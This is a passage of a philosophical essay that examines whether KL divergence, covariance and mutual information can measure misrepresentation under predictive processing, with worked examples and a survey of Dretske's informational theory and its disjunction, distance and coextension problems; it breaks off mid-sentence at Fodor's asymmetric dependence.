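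They also see that the mapping alone does not determine what counts as an error. Every generative model perfectly matches an imaginary world with the same structure as the model. If a model represented only that world, it could never be wrong, so misrepresentation requires an independent standard. That standard need not be the actual environment. Someone who imagines the dog on a beach has made no mistake if the dog is in its pen, and a reader's picture of a fictional dog can be wrong about the novel. So c can serve as the standard only if the system's state is aimed at the actual world.

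*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a similar problem about how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that the major theories of mind each assume, at some step, the kind of organisation they would have to explain. For predictive processing, that step is the prior. Mathematically, a prior is just an assignment of numbers to a set of possibilities. It is an expectation about the environment only if the system's states already divide up the environment's possible conditions according to what those conditions are. Otherwise the states are what Wu calls a statistical encoding, which captures regularities in the data without being about anything in the required sense. Deriving the prior from a higher-level prior doesn't solve the problem, because the same question arises for the higher-level prior.

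Wu's argument also applies to KL divergence, because the posterior contains the prior. One can compute the divergence between two statistical encodings as easily as between two sets of beliefs, so it can't be what turns statistical encodings into beliefs.

Kiefer and Hohwy give an account of where the hypotheses come from, and deny that a system needs an innate stock of concepts. A network that receives images can learn correlations between pixels that form edges, then correlations between edges that form shapes, and eventually objects. At the start, they say, neither the generative model nor the recognition model deserves its name. Contents emerge gradually as the network comes to resemble the environment and becomes useful because of that resemblance. Wu would reply that this kind of learning explains the encoding but not why it counts as a representation. He would add that any account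 of how the system uses the resemblance will already describe it as using a state to represent something. This second claim may not hold. We can describe how a pattern of cells helps a rat through a maze in terms of firing, turning and food, without first assuming that the cells are about the maze. Whether or not Kiefer and Hohwy's account succeeds, it relies on learned structure and its use to explain content.

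Wu also requires a misrepresentation to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that only an outside observer could notice. This affects the choice between the two measures, because only the observer can calculate the external one, which concerns the world. The internal measure concerns something that affects the system's own processing, but it compares the system only with itself. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore need both measures, together with their claim about learning, to get an error that is about the world and also affects the system's processing.

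### Misrepresentation or inexact inference?

If every positive divergence from the posterior counts as misrepresentation, a system whose posterior for the walk is 0.5625 misrepresents the world when it estimates 0.57, a divergence of about 0.0001 nats. Variational inference nearly always leaves some gap, so almost every perceptual state of such a system would be a misrepresentation, whether or not what the animal saw was there.

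Kiefer and Hohwy can reply that misrepresentation comes in degrees, like the inaccuracy of a map. But the internal measure does not separate trivial gaps from serious ones as one might expect. If the posterior for the pen is 0.51 and the estimate is 0.49, the system favours the wrong hypothesis by its own standard, yet the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If the posterior for the walk is 0.5625 and the estimate is 0.8, the system favours the right hypothesis, but the divergence is 0.125 nats.

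Kiefer and Hohwy mention another reading of the internal measure, from Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), who took the same divergence to measure "the difficulty of performing inference with the model". On this reading, a positive value means that the system has not drawn quite the conclusion that its model and evidence support. This can happen without any false belief. A juror may be more confident of a defendant's guilt than the evidence warrants, and the defendant may still be guilty. Conversely, a system may infer perfectly, with an internal measure of zero, and still be wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy describe a system that is learning how vision changes at dusk and infers, rationally but falsely, that a dog is a sheep.

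These cases are better read as inexact inference. The internal measure would measure misrepresentation in the full sense if q's content were a claim about the posterior, such as "my model and this bark make a walk 80% likely", because that claim would be false. But Kiefer and Hohwy treat q as assigning probabilities to hypotheses about the dog, and whether those hypotheses are true depends on where the dog is. The external measure is a better candidate for measuring misrepresentation, provided something else has fixed the contents and the target.

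Even a positive external measure may sometimes reflect ignorance instead of error. A system might have a single hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", for both animals. When it applies this hypothesis to a sheep, most people would say that it is right but not very specific. Kiefer and Hohwy disagree. They contrast this system with one that can consider "dog" and "sheep" separately and judge that one or the other is present. The system with only the combined category treats the two animals as one kind of thing, which makes its model simpler than the world.

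Suppose, for example, that dogs average 40 centimetres at the shoulder and sheep 80, each with a standard deviation of 5, and that the two are equally common. A system that models both with one Gaussian does best by centring it on 60 centimetres, a height that hardly any of the animals have. The KL divergence, with the world's distribution as the first argument, is then about 0.72 nats. In poor light, the system may predict its input as well as one with two hypotheses would, but over time it will predict worse. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and structural misrepresentation.

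Their conclusion depends on comparing distributions of height, or of other features in which dogs and sheep differ. If we compare only the probabilities of the system's own hypotheses, "dog-or-sheep" and "no animal", the model can match the world exactly, making the external measure zero. Merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence, so a model with coarser hypotheses can look more accurate simply because it has fewer distinctions to get wrong. Whether the system is mistaken about the sheep or merely vague therefore depends on whether the list of causes in the world has one entry for these animals or two, and someone has to choose that list before calculating the divergence.

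## Is KL divergence the same thing as covariance?

Kirchhoff and Robertson object that KL divergence is the wrong kind of quantity to measure misrepresentation, whichever list of causes someone chooses. In outline, they argue:

1. KL divergence is relative entropy.
2. Relative entropy is the same as covariance.
3. Facts about covariance do not entail facts about representational content.
4. So there is no reason to think that KL divergence measures content or misrepresentation.

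Premise 1 is true by definition, since "relative entropy" is just another name for KL divergence. Premise 3 is a common view among philosophers. The unusual claim is premise 2, which Kirchhoff and Robertson say can be reached through "a set of additional steps". A likely route is through mutual information, a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. The following steps are a reconstruction, and theirs may differ in detail:

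- Mutual information is a KL divergence.
- Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables, such as a neural signal and a condition in the world.
- Dependence between a signal and a condition is covariance.
- So KL divergence is covariance.

Mutual information is a KL divergence and measures dependence, but two variables can depend on each other and still have a covariance of zero. Even if dependence and covariance were the same, the conclusion would follow only for KL divergences that are mutual informations, and Kiefer and Hohwy's measures are not.

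### Mutual information

In the dog example, the prior is 0.7 for the pen and 0.3 for a walk, and the likelihoods of a faint bark are 0.2 and 0.6. If the bark had nothing to do with the dog's whereabouts, the probability of each combination would be the product of the two separate probabilities. It isn't:

| Combination | Joint probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| In the pen, faint bark | 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224 |
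| Out, faint bark | 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096 |
| In the pen, no faint bark | 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.476 |
| Out, no faint bark | 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.204 |

Mutual information is the KL divergence between these two columns, with the joint probabilities first:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / p(x)p(y)]

Here it comes to 0.075 nats. A KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent.

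Covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is defined only for numerical variables, so "pen" and "walk" must first be coded as numbers. Let X be 1 if the dog is out and 0 if it is in its pen, and let Y be 1 for a faint bark and 0 otherwise. E[XY] is then the probability that the dog is out and there is a faint bark, 0.18, and the covariance is 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.084. When both variables have only two possible values, as here, the covariance is zero exactly when the mutual information is zero. This may be partly why people are tempted to treat covariance and mutual information as the same thing.

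### Where covariance and mutual information come apart

There is an even closer connection for two variables that are jointly Gaussian, such as the distance of a dog and the distance at which a system seems to hear it, if both follow bell curves and are linearly related with Gaussian noise. Measure each variable in units of its own standard deviation from its own mean, so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is then the correlation, ρ. Given that X = x, Y follows a bell curve with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The ratio in the formula for mutual information equals p(y|x)/p(y), and its logarithm is

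−½ log(1 − ρ²) − (y − ρx)² / 2(1 − ρ²) + y² / 2

Mutual information is the average of this expression. The average of (y − ρx)² is 1 − ρ², so the middle term averages −½. The average of y² is 1, so the last term averages +½. They cancel, leaving

I(X;Y) = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For two jointly Gaussian variables, the covariance and the two variances determine the mutual information. A correlation of 0.8 gives −½ log(1 − 0.8²), or 0.511 nats, and a correlation of zero gives zero.

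Mutual information and covariance are still different quantities. A correlation of −0.8 also gives a mutual information of 0.511 nats, although the covariance has the opposite sign. Recording one of the distances in centimetres instead of metres makes the covariance a hundred times larger but doesn't change the mutual information.

Outside the Gaussian case, covariance can miss a dependence altogether. Suppose a dog is equally likely to be one metre to the left of a microphone on a fence, right beside it, or one metre to its right (X = −1, 0 or 1). The loudness of the bark depends only on the dog's distance from the microphone, so let Y = X², which is 0 beside the microphone and 1 at the other two positions. The averages of X and XY = X³ are both zero because the left and right positions cancel, so the covariance is zero.

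Yet Y depends completely on X. Each of the three combinations that can occur has a probability of 1/3. If X and Y were independent, the combination "left and quiet" would have a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, "right and quiet" would also have 2/9, and "beside the microphone and loud" would have 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The mutual information is

⅔ log (3/2) + ⅓ log 3 = 0.637 nats

Someone who hears the bark can tell for certain whether the dog is beside the microphone. Covariance measures only whether Y tends to rise or fall steadily as X rises, and here Y falls and then rises by the same amount. Covariance also depends on how we number the positions. If we call the left-hand position 2 instead of −1, the covariance becomes 1/3, while the mutual information is still 0.637.

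Mutual information is a relative entropy, and in this example it is positive while the covariance is zero. Premise 2 is therefore false as stated, and no additional steps could show that relative entropy is the same as covariance.

Kirchhoff and Robertson may be using "covariance" more loosely, to mean covariation. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* uses this looser sense when it discusses the view that the prediction and error signals in a brain are better understood in terms of "causal covariation or correlation" than as representations. The lecture notes *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* also describe mutual information as a measure of dependence that is "like a nonlinear version of autocovariance" (the covariance of a process with its own earlier values). If "covariance" means covariation, mutual information can fairly be said to measure it, and the microphone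 example is no longer an objection. That still leaves open whether the divergences in Kiefer and Hohwy's theory measure covariation too.

### Two distributions over the same hypotheses

Mutual information concerns two variables, such as the dog's whereabouts and the bark, whereas Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure, KL(q(h)||p(h|e)), compares two distributions over just one, the dog's whereabouts. The evidence e in the formula is one particular bark that has already happened, so it doesn't vary and nothing can covary with it.

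The table below shows how much the two can differ. It keeps the prior at 0.7 and 0.3 and varies how much a faint bark reveals. A faint bark has a total probability of 0.32 in every row. The last three columns give the divergence of q from the posterior after a faint bark, in nats, for three systems.

| Likelihood of a faint bark (pen, walk) | Mutual information | q equals the posterior | q is always 0.2 and 0.8 | q stays at the prior |
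|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.534 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| 0.05, 0.95 | 0.428 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.973 |

In the top row the bark is useless as evidence, and in the bottom row it nearly determines where the dog is. A system that infers perfectly has a divergence of zero in both rows. As the bark becomes more informative, the divergence falls for a system that always estimates 0.2 and 0.8, and rises for one that ignores the bark and keeps to its prior. So the internal measure, which reflects how well the system has used its evidence, can stay the same, fall or rise as the dependence between dog and bark increases.

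The external measure, KL(p(h|e)||c(h)), does not measure dependence either, because it is zero in every row if the system's model is correct.

The Gaussian case is similar. If a cause and a signal have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a variance of 1, the posterior for the cause has a variance of 0.36. Suppose q has the same variance as the posterior. If their centres coincide, the KL divergence is zero. If the centres are 0.6 apart, it is 0.36/0.72 = 0.5 nats, and if they are 1.2 apart, it is 2 nats. The mutual information between cause and signal is 0.511 nats in all three cases. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* derives the general version for many variables, in which the system reduces the divergence by reducing the squared gap between two means, weighted by precision. Covariance affects only how much a gap of a given size counts, because the precision matrix used for the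 weighting is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

### Where mutual information does appear

Mutual information does measure something about Bayesian inference: how much the evidence changes a system's beliefs on average. The ratio p(h,e)/p(h)p(e) equals p(h|e)/p(h), so

I(H;E) = Σ p(e) KL(p(h|e)||p(h))

In the dog example, a faint bark moves the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4375 and 0.5625, a divergence of 0.148 nats from the prior. Hearing no faint bark moves them to about 0.82 and 0.18, a divergence of 0.040 nats. A faint bark has a probability of 0.32, so the average divergence is 0.32 × 0.148 + 0.68 × 0.040 = 0.075 nats, which equals the mutual information calculated before.

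This is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, whereas the internal measure is the divergence of the system's estimate, q, from the posterior. They compare the same two distributions only if the system ignores its evidence, so that q is still the prior, and even then the order is reversed. In the bottom row of the table, the average internal measure of such a system is 0.685 nats, while the mutual information is 0.428 nats.

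The average change in belief equals the mutual information only if the evidence arrives as often as the model implies. *Knowing what to know*, a paper on choosing stimuli for experiments, makes this point about an experimenter whose prior differs from the actual population. If faint barks occurred on 50% of evenings instead of 32%, the system's beliefs would change by an average of 0.094 nats, not 0.075.

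More importantly, a system's model may imply one dependence when the world contains another. In the example of the pen behind the barn, the model implies a covariance of 0.084 between walks and faint barks. In the world, the dog is out and faintly audible on only 32 evenings in 1,000, so the covariance is 0.032 − 0.096 = −0.064. The mutual information also differs, at 0.075 nats in the model and 0.051 in the world. Yet if the system infers perfectly from its model, the internal measure is zero. Philosophers who explain content by covariation mean the dependence between a signal and actual conditions in the world, which the internal measure doesn't include.

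### Writing a divergence in terms of covariances

There is a more direct way to connect KL divergence with covariance, which doesn't go through mutual information. Bach, in *Information theory with kernel methods*, defines a relative entropy for covariance operators, which extend covariance matrices to lists of features that may be infinitely long:

D(Σp||Σq) = tr[Σp(log Σp − log Σq) − Σp + Σq]

Σp and Σq are the covariance operators of the two distributions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, two features can describe where the dog is. The first is 1 when the dog is in its pen and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when it is out and 0 otherwise. Each entry in the matrix is the average product of a pair of features, which is a covariance without the usual subtraction of E[X]E[Y]. The two features are never both 1, so the off-diagonal entries are zero, and the diagonal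 entries are the probabilities. The diagonal entries are 0.2 and 0.8 for q and 0.4375 and 0.5625 for the posterior, and the formula gives 0.125 nats, the ordinary KL divergence.

So the internal measure can be calculated from covariances, in a somewhat extended sense of "covariance", but these are covariances among features of a single variable. Premise 3 is plausible because it concerns the covariance between a signal and what it might be about, such as a pattern of neural firing and a dog. No entry in either matrix relates a state of the system to anything outside it, so this version of premise 2 doesn't give Kirchhoff and Robertson the kind of covariance their argument needs.

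### A weaker premise

None of these quantities depends on what the outcomes *are*. Mutual information depends only on probabilities. KL divergence also depends on which outcomes someone has paired with which, and covariance also depends on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. Kirchhoff and Robertson could therefore replace premise 2 with the claim that KL divergence, like covariance, is a matter of probabilities alone.

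So Kirchhoff and Robertson are right that KL divergence alone is not a sufficient measure of content. But this doesn't rule out using it to measure misrepresentation once something else has given a system's hypotheses their content, as Kiefer and Hohwy do.

The weaker premise also doesn't undermine their theory of content. They hold that a state's content comes from its role in a whole network of conditional probabilities, and a single KL divergence discards almost everything about that network. For example, every system that infers perfectly has an internal measure of zero, however many possibilities its model covers. This one number doesn't determine what the states are about, but that is no evidence that the whole network doesn't. Showing that the full set of probabilities also leaves content open would take a separate argument.

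The microphone example suggests that Kirchhoff and Robertson can't even say that KL divergence is similar enough to covariance to share its limits. The mutual information between the dog's position and the bark settles whether the two are independent, while a covariance of zero does not. Quantities calculated from the same probabilities can therefore differ in what they entail, so covariance's failure to entail content doesn't show that every other quantity based on probabilities also fails. The point about relabelling outcomes does support that conclusion, because it applies to all of these quantities, and it makes the comparison with covariance unnecessary.

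### Is free energy already about something?

In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) reply to Kirchhoff and Robertson without disputing premise 2. They accept that the information measures used under the free-energy principle are measures of "mere covariance", and that such measures can't account for misrepresentation. But they say variational free energy also has "an irreducibly semantic aspect", because it measures the discrepancy between the sensory data a system receives and the data it would expect under some hypothesis.

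They conceded more than they had to, since premise 2 is false as stated. But the difference they point to is real. We can calculate a covariance from two variables and their probabilities alone, but to calculate free energy we also need a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the data in advance and so provides a standard from which the data can depart. Misrepresentation needs something like this, because an error is always a departure from some standard.

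But a discrepancy between data and a probability distribution need not involve content. One year's rainfall can differ from the average for the past century, and a statistician can express the difference as a surprisal. The average is a prediction about the rain only if someone uses it as one. Wu's point about priors applies here too, because calling the distribution a hypothesis *about the dog* presupposes the content that the theory was meant to explain.

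Ramstead and colleagues also give an account of where the content comes from, based on a Markov blanket, the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. For an animal, these include the states of its sense organs and muscles. Given the blanket's states, the system's internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Ramstead and colleagues pair the two and interpret the internal state as encoding a belief with that distribution. They can then describe any change inside the system both as a movement of its physical states and as a revision of its beliefs. On their view, the second description comes with the system's dynamics, so an observer does not have to add it. They conclude that the objection from covariation "can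 be defeated".

Unlike a bare KL divergence, this pairing connects internal states with external ones. But the connection is statistical dependence. An internal state is paired with a distribution over external states because both correspond to the same state of the blanket. Ramstead and colleagues describe the resulting distributions as representing how variables covary. Anyone who doubts that covariation is enough for content will therefore also doubt that this pairing is enough.

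The account may also apply too widely. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can come to swing together because the beam transmits small movements between them. For each movement of the beam, there is an average position of one pendulum and a probability distribution over positions of the other, so on this account the first clock seems to have beliefs about the second. Kirchhoff and Froese (2017), in *Where There is Life There is Mind*, had already raised a similar worry about minds. Some versions of the free-energy principle cover synchronised clocks, and if minimising free energy were enough for a mind, minds might be nearly everywhere. Ramstead and colleagues make their claim about living systems, but their derivation uses only a Markov blanket and a steady state, which are not unique to living things.

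Misrepresentation is the hardest part, and Ramstead and colleagues leave a full account of it to future work. They suggest that high free energy indicates that the system's hypothesis explains the data badly, or that the system has missed a better one. But in their mathematical appendix they define the system's belief as equal to the posterior, so the KL divergence between the two is zero and free energy equals surprisal. High surprisal doesn't imply error. Snow is rare in the valley with the weather station, so it has a surprisal of 3 bits, but a report of snow on a snowy day is true. And the system that misjudges the dog behind the barn is wrong even though its average free energy is as low as it can be.

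A defender could reply that the belief equals the posterior only when the internal state is at its average for that state of the blanket, a condition *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* states explicitly. An actual internal state can fluctuate around that average, and the divergence is then positive. This allows for error, but of the same kind that Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure captures, which is departure from a posterior that may itself be wrong about the world. Ramstead and colleagues also say that these beliefs cannot be true or false. If so, they could at most be more or less accurate, and the account would still have to explain what makes them accurate about one thing rather than another.

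Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) argue in *Representation Wars* that even if reducing a KL divergence is not a representational process, the probability distributions involved are "most certainly instances of representations". Their view, like Kiefer and Hohwy's, places content in the states being compared instead of in the divergence, and premise 2, even if true, would not refute it. As evidence, they point out that the divergence can change in a right or a wrong direction, since smaller is better. But that is a standard for the process of inference, and in the barn example a system that met it would replace a correct estimate with a wrong one.

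## Why does covariance not settle what a signal represents?

Kirchhoff and Robertson's third premise is that facts about covariance do not entail facts about content. The main arguments for this premise are older than the debate over KL divergence. They concern covariation in general, so they also apply to the dependences that statistical covariance misses. They were directed mainly at the theory in Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which derives the content of beliefs from the information that signals carry.

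### Why derive content from information?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts the philosopher Dennis Stampe's 1977 argument against the older idea that a representation is about whatever it resembles. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

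Dretske developed this causal idea using the mathematical theory of communication. On his definition, a signal carries information about a condition only if it makes that condition certain. The definition applies to a brain state and a horse just as it does to a gauge and a fuel tank, and nobody has to interpret the brain state for it to carry information. Dretske thought that many cognitive scientists reversed the order of explanation when they treated information as something minds assign to events, because he wanted to explain the ability to assign it.

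Information is also selective, as beliefs are. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be just as warm, because carrying information requires a lawful dependence.

Dretske required a probability of 1 partly so that information could pass along a chain. If 0.91 were enough, a brain state could carry information about the retina, and the retina about a horse, while the probability of a horse given the brain state was only about 0.83. That is below the threshold, so the brain state would not carry information about the horse. Dretske answered the objection that nothing in nature is so reliable by saying that we always hold some background conditions fixed. For example, engineers don't count the possibility that a voltmeter's spring will turn to putty as noise.

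Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, are not persuaded. They say the theory lost support because it demands certainty and because it has trouble accounting for error.

### The disjunction problem

Someone who lives beside a field glances out of the window 1,000 times. There is a horse on 200 of these occasions and a cow on a dark night on another 50. On the remaining 750 there is something else or nothing. A certain state occurs in the person's brain whenever there is a horse, and also whenever there is a cow on a dark night, because the two look alike through the window. It never occurs otherwise. Most people would say that the state means *horse* and that the person sometimes mistakes a cow for one. But the state covaries with several conditions:

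| Condition | Probability given the state | Covariance with the state | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Cow on a dark night | 0.2 | 0.0375 | 0.073 |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |

By Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that there is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, not that there is a horse. So if its content is the information it carries, the person is right on all 250 occasions. We can remove any other supposed error the same way, by adding its cause to the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a claim of the form "A or B").

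A theory of representation can allow for error by requiring only positive correlation instead of certainty. As Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, a belief that is about whatever it is positively correlated with can occur when that thing is absent. The state could then mean *horse* and be wrong on 50 occasions. But it is also positively correlated with cows on dark nights, and if it means *cow on a dark night*, it is wrong on the 200 occasions when there is a horse. The correlation allows for error but doesn't determine which occasions are the errors. Sober and colleagues appeal to natural selection, a fact beyond the correlation, to explain why an organism would form a belief with the content X instead of "X or Y".

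The most frequent cause of a signal may not be what the signal represents. Artiga and Sebastián describe a predator that avoids honeybees and also avoids droneflies, harmless insects that look like them. Suppose that 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that each kind triggers the predator's avoidance state 60% of the time. Droneflies then cause the state more often than bees do. But a predator has no reason to avoid harmless food, so its behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like *bee* or *dangerous insect*. And if the content depended on the frequencies, killing some bees could change what the predator's brain state was about. Artiga and Sebastián use the case against theories on which a state represents the condition with which it has the strongest statistical dependence.

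### The distance problem

A horse can affect the brain only through light and the retina. In the field example, a horse-shaped pattern appears on the retina on exactly the 250 occasions when the brain state occurs, because a cow on a dark night produces the same pattern as a horse. The pattern therefore has the same three figures as the bottom row of the table. It covaries with the state more closely than horses do, and if the state were about the pattern, the person would again never be wrong.

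Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* describes the general structure as screening off. Once we know the retinal pattern, learning whether a horse or a cow produced it doesn't change the probability of the brain state. Dretske's own principle adds to the difficulty, because it implies that the last link in a perfectly reliable chain carries information about every earlier link. The brain state would then carry information about the animal, the light and the retina alike.

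Dretske noted, however, that the sensory inputs behind a single belief may have no physical property in common. A horse looks different from the front and from the side, and sometimes one only hears it. No single retinal pattern therefore covaries with the belief as well as horses do. But the disjunction "this pattern, or that pattern, or that sound" does, so the distance problem has become a disjunction problem.

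The philosopher Peter Schulte proposed in 2018 that a sensory state is about something outside the body only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism compensates for changes at the sense organ, so that a horse doesn't seem to shrink as it walks away. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of his proposal is a restricted version of one Dretske made in 1986, and that he doesn't argue for the restriction.

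Solving the disjunction and distance problems together is harder than solving either alone. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that use only causal connections and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle one problem or the other, but none could handle both. This doesn't prove that no such theory could, and Roche and Sober think one possible response to their result has some promise.

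### The coextension problem

A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, and vice versa. Let X be 1 if a triangle has equal sides and 0 otherwise, and let X′ be 1 if it has equal angles and 0 otherwise. The two variables have the same value for every triangle, so for any signal Y,

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X′Y] − E[X′]E[Y]

Covariance can't distinguish representing a triangle as having equal sides from representing it as having equal angles, because every triangle with one property has the other. Mutual information and other statistics can't either. Yet a child can believe that a triangle has equal sides without having thought about its angles. Unlike the disjunction problem, this difficulty in determining which content a state has doesn't threaten the possibility of error, because both candidate contents are true of the same triangles.

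Dretske's account can distinguish properties that go together only by accident. Suppose that every sphere in some area happens to be plastic. A brain state can depend on an object's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, since no law connects the two. But Dretske accepted that if a law of nature guarantees that whatever is F is also G, a signal can't carry the information that something is F without carrying the information that it is G. A person can still believe that something is F without believing that it is G, so Dretske needed more than information to explain belief.

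Suppose a child has learned to recognise water. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so why isn't the child's concept *contains oxygen*? Dretske's answer was to test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't respond to them, the child's response to water depends on something else in the signal. This answer works well when one property also occurs without the other. No such test can show whether a concept of a triangle represents equal sides or equal angles, because no triangle has one without the other.

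### The relabelling argument

Suppose now that horses and cows are equally common, and that a state occurs for 90% of horses and 10% of cows. The mutual information between the kind of animal and the state is 0.368 nats. If we exchange the two animals throughout, so that the state occurs for 10% of horses and 90% of cows, the formula contains the same terms in a different order and the result is still 0.368. In general, for any one-to-one exchange π of the outcomes,

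I(π(X);Y) = I(X;Y)

KL divergence has the same symmetry. The covariance is −0.2 if a horse counts as 1 and a cow as 0, and 0.2 if we swap these arbitrary numbers.

So the value of an information measure can't determine whether a state is about horses or cows. Dretske had a related reason for not looking for content in the averages of communication theory. We can average the amounts of information two messages carry, but we can't average the news that his grandmother has had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married.

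The relabelling argument does not, however, refute the view that covariation explains content. That view starts from the fact that a state occurs mostly with horses, not from the number 0.368, and exchanging the animals changes that fact. Arguing against this view requires the disjunction, distance and coextension problems, which arise even when we know exactly which conditions a state occurs with.

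Prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes can produce something like the exchange in a real person. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) offers this case as an illustration and reports no measurements. An object on the left now affects the wearer's visual system as an object on the right did before, and at least at first the wearer reaches to the wrong side. It is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses. The case shows that the amount of information can stay the same while errors appear.

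The state that used to go with an object on the right is now just as reliable a sign of an object on the left. A defender of covariation who says the wearer's states are wrong, because they used to go with the other side, must therefore explain why the old pairing is the standard. That explanation must rely on something besides the strength of the dependence, such as how the states were used before or how the wearer's arm still responds to them.

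### Information, usability and use

The prism glasses example is part of a larger comparison by Baker and colleagues, who distinguish three levels at which researchers in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science think about representation.

In the least demanding sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. A person's heart rate then represents how excited they are. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, but also the boundary between two objects and part of a texture. This usage suits much of machine learning, where researchers want to compare a network's hidden layers without first settling a philosophical question. But it provides no principle for identifying misrepresentations or for choosing among the cell's possible contents.

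The next level requires information to be *usable*, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format from which the system could plausibly extract it, or both. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make that information accessible. Researchers often test for a usable format by checking whether a simple linear formula can recover the information from neural activity.

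Goals give researchers a way to identify errors. Suppose a brain region responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, its activity could represent "face or face-like object" without error. If the region's task is to identify other humans, however, its response to a socket is a mistake. But the researcher has to decide what the task is, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that appealing to goals provides no way to settle disagreements about it.

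The remaining level requires the system to *use* the state, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many neurons may carry information about the direction while only some affect the judgement. On this approach, only the neurons that affect the judgement represent the direction. The prism wearer's error then looks like misuse, because information about the object's position is available in the visual system but leads the hand to the wrong place.

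Baker and colleagues don't rank the three levels, since each serves different research. They also caution that showing a state's causal role doesn't by itself establish its content. Decades ago, scientists identified neural representations that support prey detection in frogs, but they still disagree about what these stand for.

### Learning and function

Stampe suggested that only the causes that operate in normal conditions fix a state's content. Dark nights would count as abnormal, so the cow seen on a dark night would not be part of the content. But this doesn't solve the distance problem, because horses produce retinal patterns in good light too. Fodor also objected that if only horses cause the state in good light, its content could be *horse* or *horse in good light*, and the covariation is consistent with both.

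Dretske appealed to learning instead. Parents teach a child the word "bird" with examples of birds and other things, and correct the child's mistakes, until the child develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", Dretske counts this as a false belief, because the aeroplane activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds. He compared the structure to blue ink on a map, which stands for water even where the mapmaker has misplaced it.

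Fodor objected that learning has no definite end. Children use a word correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and no moment separates practice from real mistakes. He also objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we must consider what would have happened during training. Suppose someone learns to recognise horses and the next day mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night. The same cow would have set off the same state during training, so the training seems to have produced a detector of cows on dark nights as well as horses. If we say that the teacher meant to teach the concept of a horse, we explain the content of the learner's state by the content of the teacher's intention. Artiga and Sebastián likewise conclude that the original difficulties return within the learning period.

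Dretske's reply about water makes this problem harder. He proposed testing the child with varied samples, but a horse detector tested that way would respond to cows on dark nights. A test of present sensitivity therefore rules out *contains oxygen* for the child but supports the unwanted disjunction *horse or cow on a dark night* for the detector.

Dretske's later work relied on function, and his theory was one of the first now classed as teleosemantic. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell, whose ring still means that someone is at the door because the bell's purpose is to indicate that. The bell gets its function from people, as a fuel gauge does, but Dretske thought that biological needs could give natural states functions without anyone's intentions. As *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* summarises the view, a brain state whose function is to indicate that it is dark has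 the content that it is dark.

When a signal covaries with more than one condition, its function can determine which one it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the height of the mercury in a simple thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same device could serve as a pressure gauge. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on its function.

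Natural functions are harder to determine. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere they direct it towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held overhead can draw it upwards to its death. In that case the internal magnets have misrepresented the water if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both functions are consistent with how the magnets help the bacterium survive.

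In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that some of the ways it fails suggest a better theory. Many philosophers have since tried to use functions to determine content, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still counts indeterminacy among the most important unanswered objections to this approach.

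### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to learning or function. He proposed in 1987 that causes of error depend on the cause that fixes the content, while that cause doesn't depend on them. Applied to the person by the window, the theory is that a state means *horse* if:

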